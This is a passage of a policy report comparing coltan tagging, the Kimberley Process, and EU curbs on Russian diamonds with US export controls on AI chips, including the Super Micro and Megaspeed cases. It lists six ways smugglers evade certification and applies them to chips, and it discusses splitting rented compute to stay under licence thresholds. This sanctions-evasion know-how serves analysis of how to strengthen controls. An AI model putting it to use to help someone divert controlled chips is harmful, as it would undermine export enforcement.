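ITSCI objects that Global Witness identified no specific shipment that financed the conflict and relied on companies' general associations with Rwanda. It denies that Rwandan agents get unlimited tags and points to its own enforcement. It suspended four of the exporters that Global Witness named, and in 2025 it recorded 184 incidents of implausible output, misused tags and similar problems, 44 of them high-risk. ITSCI also says it is no longer the dominant scheme in Rwanda. This is fair for tin and tungsten, but the coltan it tagged in 2025 still equaled 62% of the amount other countries recorded importing from Rwanda that year.

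ITSCI is right that the investigators didn't trace a shipment, but it holds the records that might allow someone to do so. Global Witness asked for suppliers' transactions and each mine's production figures, and ITSCI refused, citing commercial confidentiality, which the OECD's guidance recognises. ITSCI also says that it doesn't certify minerals and only gives companies information for their own due diligence, though buyers often treat the tags as more than that.

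Rwanda denied the UN experts' allegations, according to iNFOnews' *UN experts say Rwanda supported rebels in Congo and smuggled minerals*. Its mining board didn't respond to Global Witness. ITSCI argues that Rwanda mines coltan itself and that investment has increased its output, so smuggling can't explain all of the rise in exports.

The Luxembourg trading company Traxys confirmed buying from African Panther Resources and two newer exporters but denied that the ore was Congolese. It said it had traced the ore to particular Rwandan mines and had stopped buying Rwandan tantalum in May 2025. Halcyon, a trader in the United Arab Emirates, admitted buying from Kanzamin but objected, as ITSCI had, that nobody had produced evidence about a specific transaction. Three Chinese smelters denied buying conflict ore and said their due diligence followed the OECD's guidance.

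Several replies relied on the certificates in dispute. Novacore, which buys most of Boss Mining Solution's coltan, said the shipments met ITSCI's requirements. Samsung had no concerns about a Chinese smelter because it had passed an audit. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which runs the audits, rejected the charge that they can't ensure clean supply. It said ore may sit in a warehouse for more than a year, so an audit may not yet have covered the shipments in question. This could explain why an audit missed recent ore, but it also means manufacturers may rely on a pass for a year or more before anyone examines the ore they are using.

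### Six ways around the scheme

The evidence from Rwanda points to five ways of giving smuggled ore a clean record, and a sixth method that lets a company carry on after being caught.

1. Using tags at another mine. The tag is genuine but the ore comes from somewhere else. One trader told Global Witness that he collected tags in Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border, before the ore had even entered Rwanda.
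2. Mixing with legal ore. Once an exporter has combined the two, every bag contains some ore that matches its papers.
3. Relabelling across a border. Ore that nobody may export from Congo becomes saleable as a Rwandan product. Each further sale through a trading hub puts another company between the smelter and the mine.
4. Inflating output at a compliant site. ITSCI recorded a mismatch between reported production and actual activity at four mines of one company, Jasper Mining Supplies. A quiet mine with a generous estimate can lend its name to other people's ore.
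5. Capturing the local inspectors. A smuggler said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. ITSCI's denial concerns its own tags, and it adds that other schemes' tags may be available without limit.
6. Changing the name or the certifier. When ITSCI suspended the exporter Sunrise Metal Company in April 2025, a new firm with the same address began shipping to three of its former customers. Other suspended exporters joined Better Mining, a competing scheme, which denies having tagged conflict ore.

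All six methods could work with AI chips. An operator could present a genuine serial number for a chip in another building, or use undeclared machines alongside declared ones in the same training run. A reseller could change a shipment's stated destination in a third country. A data centre with a clean record could claim work that its chips were too few or too busy to do. An inspector could take a bribe, and a blacklisted buyer could register a new company. Better tags would mainly help with the first method. To catch inflated output, someone has to compare a site's total claimed output, across all its customers, with its capacity. Outsiders can't do that with ITSCI's published totals or the smelter audits.

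### Testing the ore itself

Geologists have tried to determine where ore came from by examining the ore itself instead of relying on its papers. Deposits differ in age and in the trace elements in their minerals, so a grain of coltan carries some evidence of where it formed. (Researchers have looked for similar traces of chips in a model's weights.) Since 2006 Germany's geological survey, BGR, has developed a test called the analytical fingerprint. BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* describes it as an optional check on the origin declared in a shipment's documents.

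A technician mounts several hundred grains on a polished section and scans them with an electron microscope to identify the minerals. The laboratory then picks about 50 grains of the ore, according to BGR. A laser vaporises a little of each grain, and a mass spectrometer measures the elements in the vapour. These measurements also give an estimate of the sample's age. *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting* (Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski, 2020) explains that analysts compare the results with reference samples collected earlier at the declared mine. The analysts conclude only whether the declared origin is plausible.

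Analysts can compare the samples using a standard statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each concentration of a given element, they calculate the share of grains in each sample that falls below it. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares. It is 0 if the samples have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Two samples from the same mine never match perfectly, so the test needs a cut-off above which an origin counts as implausible.

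Gäbler and colleagues tried this on seven samples of cassiterite, an ore of tin, from one deposit. The distances between them averaged about 0.23. The test accepted all 42 comparisons when the cut-off was three standard deviations above the average (roughly 0.35), but wrongly rejected four when it was two (roughly 0.31). A looser cut-off rejects fewer honest sellers but lets more false declarations through, and seven samples are too few to estimate how often either mistake would happen across a whole region's trade.

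The test also depends on a library of reference samples. Analysts have nothing to compare a shipment with if nobody has sampled the mine, which is a problem where miners keep opening new pits by hand. In an early account of its pilot project, BGR claimed that the method could "unequivocally localise" the deposit a shipment came from. It later described the result more modestly, as a verdict of plausible or implausible.

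Mixing smuggled ore with legitimate ore can defeat the test. If 10% of a shipment is smuggled, the share of grains below any given concentration can differ by at most 0.1 from that of a fully legitimate shipment. A typical distance of 0.23 would rise to about 0.33 at most, which would still pass the looser cut-off in the tin trial. Only about five of the 50 grains in the sample would be smuggled. A shipment made up mostly of Rubaya ore should be easier to catch, provided that the ore differs enough from that of the declared mine. The test has to take place before the ore reaches the plant, because smelting destroys the grains.

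Despite these limits, a fingerprint would be much harder to forge than a logbook entry, and Global Witness reports that most specialists consider the method precise. It cost millions of dollars to develop, but nobody has ever used it for its intended purpose. The test is optional, and a natural resources expert told Global Witness that Rwanda had repeatedly refused to apply it and had questioned its reliability.

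Some buyers cite their own tests. Halcyon says that "geo-fingerprinting" of the coltan it bought from North Kivu in 2023 rules out Rubaya as the source, and Traxys says the mineralogy of its Rwandan ore differs from that of Congolese ore. They may be right, but outsiders would need to know who chose the samples and be able to retest them before treating the results as independent evidence.

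## What did diamond certification achieve, and where did it fail?

Traders and smelters set up their own system for tagging coltan. Diamonds have a stricter system, at least on paper, because governments issue the certificates and have agreed not to trade diamonds with countries outside the scheme. It is called the Kimberley Process, after the South African mining town where the governments first met in 2000, and it formally began in January 2003.

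The scheme grew out of a failed attempt to certify diamonds one country at a time. In the 1990s rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars by selling diamonds. The UN Security Council banned Angolan diamonds in 1998 unless the government had certified them, and took similar action on Sierra Leone in 2000. *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) describes how the rebels smuggled their stones through neighbouring countries that required no certificate of origin. At the time a diamond needed papers only from the last country that had exported it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Policing 'blood' diamonds*. An Angolan stone could therefore become a legal export of the country next door. To stop this, the rules had to cover all the neighbours and the buyers at once.

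### How the scheme works

When a parcel of rough (uncut) diamonds crosses a border, four things are supposed to happen.

1. The mining country controls the stones from the mine to the point of export, usually by licensing diggers and traders and making them keep records of sales.
2. A government office checks the parcel, seals it in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate. The certificate lists the weight, the value, the exporter and the importer. It also names the country of origin if all the stones come from one country.
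3. The importing government compares the parcel with the certificate and confirms to the exporting government that it has arrived.
4. Both governments add the shipment to their statistics. The scheme publishes each country's production and trade, so outsiders can compare what one country shipped with what others received.

Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so any country with mines or cutting factories has a strong reason to join. The scheme isn't a treaty, and each government has to write the rules into its own law. Participants file annual reports and host review visits by teams drawn from other governments, the industry and campaign groups. In 2026 the monitoring group finalised six reports on such visits, and participants submitted 54 annual reports for the previous year, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence,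 compliance and credibility* (2026).

Enforcement is weaker. For most of its history the scheme had no headquarters, staff or budget, though it now has a small secretariat in Botswana. It has expelled hardly any participants. Participants make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change in the rules.

The certificates attest only that a parcel contains no conflict diamonds, which the scheme defines as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflict "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". The definition doesn't cover diamonds linked to killings by government soldiers, abuses by mine security guards, or wars that a government funds with its diamond revenue. It also doesn't cover polished stones.

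### Evidence that it helped

The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, since the European Union counts as one, and it estimates that they mine about 99.8% of the world's rough diamonds. A parcel without a certificate therefore has almost no legal market. That percentage measures participation by producers, not how many stones anyone has traced.

According to Binzel and colleagues, official diamond exports from producing countries rose significantly after the Kimberley Process began, which suggests that some of the trade moved from smuggling to legal channels. But Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found that the scheme reduced trade in rough diamonds from countries with internal conflicts. The scheme affected trade with smaller partners as well as with the big trading hubs.

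Binzel and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of violence. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and identified 689 where rivers are likely to have carried diamonds away from the rock that formed them. Individual diggers can reach these "alluvial" diamonds with simple tools, so rebels can profit from them easily. The researchers used geology instead of mining records because fighting affects where people dig. They then compared how likely battles were in the diamond squares and in the other squares from 1997 to 2013.

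Before the scheme, 8.6% of the diamond squares saw at least one battle in an average year. From 2002 to 2005, the likelihood of a battle fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the other squares, a drop of nearly two thirds. The period starts in 2002 because governments had begun issuing certificates before the official launch.

Several wars ended in those years for other reasons, so it is hard to measure how much the scheme contributed. Binzel and colleagues found that Angola and Sierra Leone, whose wars ended in 2002, did not account for the whole result. When they compared squares within the same country and year, and controlled for other changes, the drop was still 4.5 points. This comparison removes the effect of any peace deal that calmed a whole country equally. But peace deals calm the places where people were fighting, which in some of these wars were the diamond fields, so they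 may still explain part of the drop.

A comparison with gold gives more reason to credit the scheme. Fighting did not fall similarly in areas suited to small-scale gold mining, which is what we would expect if a rule about diamonds caused the decline. It did not rise there either, whereas armed groups in eastern Congo appear to have moved to gold after the American conflict-minerals law. The scheme probably reduced fighting, though perhaps by less than the headline estimate.

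Diamond certification may have achieved this without tracing stones very well. Binzel and colleagues cite research on Sierra Leone suggesting that strict enforcement matters less than whether governments keep rebels' diamonds out of the legal market, by formal or informal means. If most producing countries manage that, rebels have trouble selling their diamonds.

### False papers and a neighbour's certificates

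The crudest way to cheat is to forge a certificate. Fakes have turned up repeatedly, but an importer can catch one by asking the government named on it whether it issued that number. A genuine certificate issued on false information is harder to detect. In 2005 the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada reported that Brazilian exporters had obtained valid certificates by naming mining sites that had not produced the stones. This is much like putting a genuine ore tag on a bag from another mine. Brazil halted its exports for several months in 2006 while it tightened its controls.

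The published statistics can expose this kind of fraud when it is large enough, because they allow a mass balance for a whole country. In 2004 a review team found that the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. The scheme removed the country from its list of participants and readmitted it in 2007. This was probably the best use anyone has made of the statistics, but it depended on a gross discrepancy. Where thousands of people dig along rivers, the production figure is little more than an estimate, and officials can raise it to hide smuggled stones. As with coltan, shipping delays can also explain some mismatches between two countries' trade figures.

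An export ban does little when a neighbouring country can still certify diamonds, as the case of the Central African Republic showed. The scheme suspended the country in May 2013, after the Séléka rebel alliance seized the capital, but digging continued. UN experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken out about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, since the suspension. Some of the stones went to Cameroon, which belongs to the scheme and mines a few diamonds, so traders there could pass them off as local. From 2015 the scheme allowed exports from districts it judged free of armed groups. This created a similar loophole within the country, because diggers in barred districts could carry stones to approved ones. Participants lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024.

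### Marange and the campaigners who left

The scheme could act against the Central African Republic because the armed men there were rebels, whereas in Zimbabwe they were government soldiers. Thousands of people had rushed to dig for diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, after a discovery in 2006. The army took over the fields in late 2008, and Human Rights Watch concluded that soldiers had killed more than 200 people.

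None of this made Marange's stones conflict diamonds under the definition. Participants restricted exports from the fields in November 2009, but because of smuggling and poor controls, which Zimbabwe could address with fences and paperwork. A photograph published by The Christian Science Monitor shows Abbey Chikane, the scheme's appointed monitor, displaying Zimbabwe's new certificate in Harare in August 2010. Governments argued over further shipments for another year, then cleared Marange's exports in November 2011. After that, a buyer could receive a Marange diamond with a valid certificate and no indication of what had happened there.

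Global Witness left the scheme the following month, saying that most consumers still couldn't be sure where their diamonds came from or whether their purchases funded violence. The Canadian group IMPACT, formerly Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2017, arguing that governments' internal controls didn't provide the traceability needed to show that a diamond was clean. The two groups' reports on Angola and Sierra Leone had helped bring the scheme about. Other campaigners stayed. They work through the Civil Society Coalition, which attends meetings but has no vote.

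### What the defenders say

The scheme's supporters judge it by its original goal of stopping rebels from selling diamonds. South Africa's mining minister, Susan Shabangu, said that 99% of the diamonds traded worldwide were conflict free, according to SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). India, which chaired the scheme in 2026, presented it at the United Nations as a way to keep terrorist groups from exploiting natural resources, according to IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds, India at UN projects way to curb illegal exploitation* (2026).

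The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The industry estimated that conflict diamonds made up only about 4% of the trade in the late 1990s, though some critics estimated up to 15%. The 99% figure also counts every stone outside the definition of a conflict diamond as conflict free, including those from Marange.

Many African producers make a stronger argument, that bringing governments' conduct into the definition would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, the industry's body in the scheme, wants a new definition but also stresses what producers stand to lose. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that he named Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Angola as countries where diamonds can pay for schools, hospitals and roads. The sovereignty argument also has a practical side, because the scheme depends on governments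 to issue the certificates, and a government that expects an accusation has less reason to cooperate. The drawback is that nobody outside a government certifies its diamonds, even when that government is under suspicion.

### Why a polished stone is hard to trace

Traders sort rough diamonds by size, shape and quality, because cutters want matching stones and don't much care which country they came from. A parcel may therefore contain diamonds from several countries. For years the scheme accepted certificates that described such a parcel only as "mixed", without listing the countries.

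Most of these parcels end up in India. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reports that India cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough in 2025. The scheme covers only rough stones, so the certificate no longer applies once a diamond is cut. Cutting often removes at least half of a diamond's weight, along with its natural surface, and may turn one rough stone into two polished ones. After that, buyers rely on sellers' word. The World Diamond Council asks traders to put a declaration on every invoice, and a revised version became compulsory for rough, polished and jewellery sales when a transition period ended on 21 September 2026, according to *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing* (Nkomfe, 2026). Each seller repeats the previous seller's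 assurance, and the final buyer cannot check the original one.

Laboratory tests can't reliably identify the country a polished diamond came from either. Diamond is almost pure carbon, and its traces of other elements vary too much within a deposit and overlap too much between deposits. The German test for coltan also relies on many grains from each shipment, while a jeweller may have only one diamond to test.

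Traceability systems try to solve this by scanning the stone before it is cut. An operator at or near the mine scans the rough diamond and records its shape, weight and internal flaws in a database. The factory scans it again before cutting and links the record to the resulting polished stones. An inspector can later check whether the flaws, weight and cutting plan are consistent. De Beers, one of the largest diamond companies, runs a platform of this kind called Tracr. These systems can track a stone well once it is in the database, but they depend on whoever makes the first entry. If someone brings a smuggled diamond to the mine before the first scan, the database will list the wrong origin. Large mines can afford the scanners, but they are usually too expensive for people who dig for diamonds in riverbeds.

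### The attempt to exclude Russian diamonds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed the definition's limits on a much larger scale than Marange had, because Russia mines roughly 30% of the world's rough diamonds by volume. Russian diamonds help fund a war, but a government is waging it, so they qualify for certificates. In December 2023, the G7 agreed to restrict imports of Russian diamonds independently of the scheme. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) puts Russia's diamond revenue at about €4 billion a year, of which €1.5 billion came from the EU.

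The EU introduced its ban in stages.

| From | Rule for imports into the EU |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | No diamonds that come directly from Russia |
| 1 March 2024 | No Russian diamonds of 1 carat or more that another country has processed |
| 1 September 2024 | The same, from 0.5 carats |
| 1 March 2025 | Rough diamonds of mixed origin need a Kimberley certificate that lists every country of mining |
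| 1 January 2026 | Polished diamonds of 0.5 carats or more need a signed statement of origin |

Rough diamonds were the easier part, because 99.99% of the EU's rough imports already passed through Belgium. All rough stones above the weight limit now go to a government office in Antwerp, which inspects them, checks their papers and registers a certificate number. Stones that pass don't have to return. The office still relies heavily on the Kimberley certificate for the country of mining, so a false origin accepted under the Kimberley system can pass the new check too.

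The EU wanted more than paperwork to link each polished diamond to a certified rough one, because cutting breaks that link. European Commission (2023) described a plan to register each rough diamond in the country that mined it and then physically check the stone when it reached a G7 country. The trade magazine JCK reported that a system based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single user can quietly alter, would certify every rough and polished diamond over half a carat from September 2024.

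The EU postponed the requirement twice. In June 2024 it moved the date to March 2025, after De Beers and others asked for more time (Freedman, 2024, *EU Adds Key Exemptions to Russian Diamond Sanctions*). Just before that date, it gave importers of polished stones until January 2026 to comply. Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* attributes the second delay to uncertainty about the rules and the industry's lack of preparation.

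Producers and cutters also objected to the cost. The presidents of Angola, Botswana and Namibia protested to the G7 in early 2024 that sending stones through Antwerp would burden countries that had nothing to do with the war. In India, Deccan Chronicle's *Diamond exporters relieved as G7 postpones diamond traceability requirement* described certification as cumbersome and costly. These complaints are partly self-interested, but honest small traders do have to pay for a system mainly intended to catch others.

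In December 2025 the EU abandoned the January deadline for digital tracking. The Commission blamed "a lack of coherence on the evidence requirements applied internationally". In other words, importing countries had not agreed on what counts as proof. Importers of polished diamonds now sign a "due diligence statement" that the stones aren't Russian and that the importer has taken reasonable steps to verify this. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires this statement from 24 April 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, lists the change under "reinforced traceability evidence" but notes that the statements replace certificates. The new rule standardises what importers must sign, but it is much weaker than the plan it replaced.

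Belgium's checks on where imported diamonds were mined can rest on weak evidence. AWDC (2026), Antwerp's diamond trade body, told its members in February that officials would pick shipments at random after they had cleared customs and give the importer ten days to send supporting documents. It expected officials to ask for some documents at import once the law was in place. Records from a tracking platform count as strong evidence, but an importer may also rely on its own stock list and a supplier's email confirming the country of mining. AWDC calls this a "best-effort case", though a dishonest supplier could easily send a false confirmation.

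Some Russian diamonds can still enter the EU legally. The ban on jewellery made in other countries with Russian stones has no start date, so a diamond that the EU would refuse loose can arrive in a ring made in India. The weight limit applies to the diamond as it arrives, so a one-carat Russian stone cut to 0.45 carats outside Russia is not banned. Old stocks are exempt if the owner can show that they left Russia before the rules took effect. The United States has a similar exemption, which it extended in August 2026 to September 2027, according to IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*. These exemptions are reasonable, but someone can misstate the date when a stone left Russia.

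As of late 2026, rough diamonds undergo a physical inspection in Antwerp, while polished diamonds enter on a statement signed by the importer. IDEX Online described the statement as an interim step towards compulsory digital tracking, for which the EU had set no date. JCK reported that traders were relieved. An industry representative told the magazine that large companies were well advanced with their tracking systems, while some smaller ones had not started.

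### Another plenary without a new definition

Participants have tried for years to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. A three-year review ended without agreement in New Delhi in 2019, and a meeting in Gaborone in 2022 also failed to reach one. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed wording that the World Diamond Council thought had broad support. But talks in Dubai that November collapsed after five days. Western countries wanted the definition to cover armed forces acting for a state, and many African producers refused. The Civil Society Coalition said that vetoes had come from all sides.

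The latest plenary took place in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. VanderLinden opened it by asking for an immediate decision instead of another round of reviews, and closed it by confirming that participants hadn't reached one. He didn't say who had objected. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* quotes the Civil Society Coalition's assessment that participants couldn't agree "on whether to even acknowledge concerns" about diamonds financing Russia's war. Russia is a participant, so under the consensus rule it can veto any definition that would cover its own diamonds. States negotiating an agreement on AI chips could face the same problem if they define a violation narrowly to get everyone to sign and then need everyone's consent to widen the definition.

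The plenary did settle some administrative matters, including the secretariat's 2027 budget and the choice of Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028. Ghana will chair it in 2027, and the World Diamond Council intends to ask Ghana to reopen the talks on the definition.

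## How do restricted AI chips reach buyers who may not have them?

Rough diamonds need a government certificate every time they cross a border, but nothing similar accompanies an AI chip. The United States requires a licence for some sales and relies largely on sellers to find out who their buyers are. Smugglers have evaded these controls, often with methods like those used to smuggle ore. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in another country, an option that buyers of minerals lack, and for years this was generally lawful.

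### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Another company builds them into servers, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before they reach a data centre. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. Because the factories are abroad, US law enforcement also has fewer chances to notice or intercept a diverted chip.

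Several companies are supposed to check the buyer along the way.

1. The designer chooses which server makers and cloud companies to supply. Nvidia says it follows the US government's lists of barred buyers, and it also keeps a "no sell" list of its own.
2. The server maker is often the exporter. It has to find out where the machines are going and apply for a licence if the law requires one.
3. Distributors and resellers have the same duty when they send a controlled chip to another country or, in some cases, pass it on within one. They may have no record in the business, like the drinks company that supplied the servers for Moonshot's alleged rental in Qingyang.
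4. Since November 2026, the data centre has had to check who owns the customers that rent large amounts of its computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, looks for violations using trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips and site visits abroad, but it can't watch every resale. When chips go to a country that needs no licence, the seller's duty depends largely on what it knows about their final use. A seller who honestly believes a false answer about that use may have done nothing wrong, much as an electronics company can satisfy the conflict-minerals rule with its suppliers' assurances.

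### What the United States lets China buy

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to send H200s to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence.

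An exporter of H200s has to meet many conditions. The sales must not delay orders from American customers, and total H200 shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application has to name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

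Laboratory testing can establish what the chips are when they leave the United States. The conditions on their later use are much harder to enforce, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. The owner can move the chips after import, and a shell company can hide who benefits from them.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but had stopped shipping them by 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt that day without giving a reason. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly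 waiting in Hong Kong for its approval. A Chinese developer may therefore be unable to get H200s even if Washington would allow the sale.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents chips sends its code and data over the internet to a data centre, trains the model there and downloads the weights, so the chips don't move. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power in this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't buy a Blackwell could therefore generally use one in Malaysia. Tang and Tran described cloud access in February 2026 as "a path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls were meant to restrict.

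Some rentals may still have broken the law. Rules from 2023 restricted shipments of chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf, so a rental's legality could depend on how the data centre had obtained its chips and for whom. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the government's latest statements about whether earlier rentals were legal as "significant but contestable".

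Those statements appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule addresses the use of chips by companies that don't own them. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and data centres that already had them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media.

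The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells that Unemployment Labs thinks trained Kimi K3 would be at least six times this limit. A developer might try to stay below the limit by renting from several providers. The rule adds together data centres that work as a linked whole, but unconnected providers may not count as linked and might not know about each other. Some months before the rule, experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought a limit might have to be ten times lower to catch work split across ten clusters. Splitting would slow a large training run, because its chips constantly pool their results,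 but would matter less for small experiments or for generating training data.

Cloud providers already measure customers' use to bill them, so a rented server can leave better records than a smuggled one. The records help only if the provider knows who the customer is, and Chinese companies have reportedly used intermediaries to hide their identity. Tang and Tran also warn that restrictions on renting could push buyers back towards smuggling, much as armed groups in eastern Congo seem to have turned to gold.

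### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

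Prosecutors allege that servers with H200 and B200 chips went to a shell company in Southeast Asia, which sent them on to customers in China. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another person loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers. An inspector who compared the serial numbers on the dummy servers with the invoice would then have found that they matched.

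Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or every detail of the alleged method. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027, according to Patel. The $2.5 billion is the value of the technology in the alleged conspiracy, and some of that technology may never have reached China.

### Megaspeed's purchases

Far more documents exist about Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, but they prove less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. It also found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

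Reuters reviewed internal records covering 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. They list a larger total, $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The two totals don't necessarily conflict, because contracted hardware may arrive later or not at all.

Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. At about $3.5 million each, these were probably racks of 72 chips rather than ordinary servers of eight, which would make the order nearly 32,000 chips. Another entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power. The records don't identify who ultimately used that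 power or show any hardware reaching China. If the machines stayed in Southeast Asia and Alibaba rented them, nobody smuggled anything, and the arrangement may have been lawful at the time.

The financing also makes it harder to say who controlled the machines. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024. Apex could claim the equipment if the subsidiary failed to meet certain obligations. Apex also paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power, though a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data centres and their customers. An ownership register would still list the Megaspeed subsidiary as the owner, even though an Alibaba company had a claim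 on the equipment and may have paid for much of the computing power.

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected its premises with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and several related companies, citing a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diversion. Nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating whether Megaspeed and others made false declarations when buying servers.

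Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the blacklisting. Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "debunked", although it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. A successful inspection would be good evidence that the hardware was in the right building that day, but would reveal little about who was using it remotely. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro allegations could also mislead an inspector who checked only the labels.

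### How many chips reach China?

C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the proper credentials. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These amounts are very small compared with those in the Super Micro charges, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

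Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Any such figure requires assumptions about undetected smuggling. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have used such reports to estimate the total with statistical models.

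The total number of smuggled chips is hard to estimate mainly because, as Feldgoise stresses, nobody knows what share investigators have found. If they have found between a tenth and half of the chips, the true total is between two and ten times the known one, so the same set of cases can support estimates that differ by a factor of five.

The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the alleged Super Micro scheme would buy about 83,000 chips, and probably fewer because a server contains other expensive parts. Even if all of them reached China, they would account for less than a fifth of the estimated 450,000. The rest would have to come from other schemes, including many that the authorities may not have discovered.

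### Do chip smugglers use the same methods as ore smugglers?

The evidence on Rwandan coltan suggested six ways to evade a tagging scheme. Some have close parallels in the chip cases, though several of those parallels are based on allegations.

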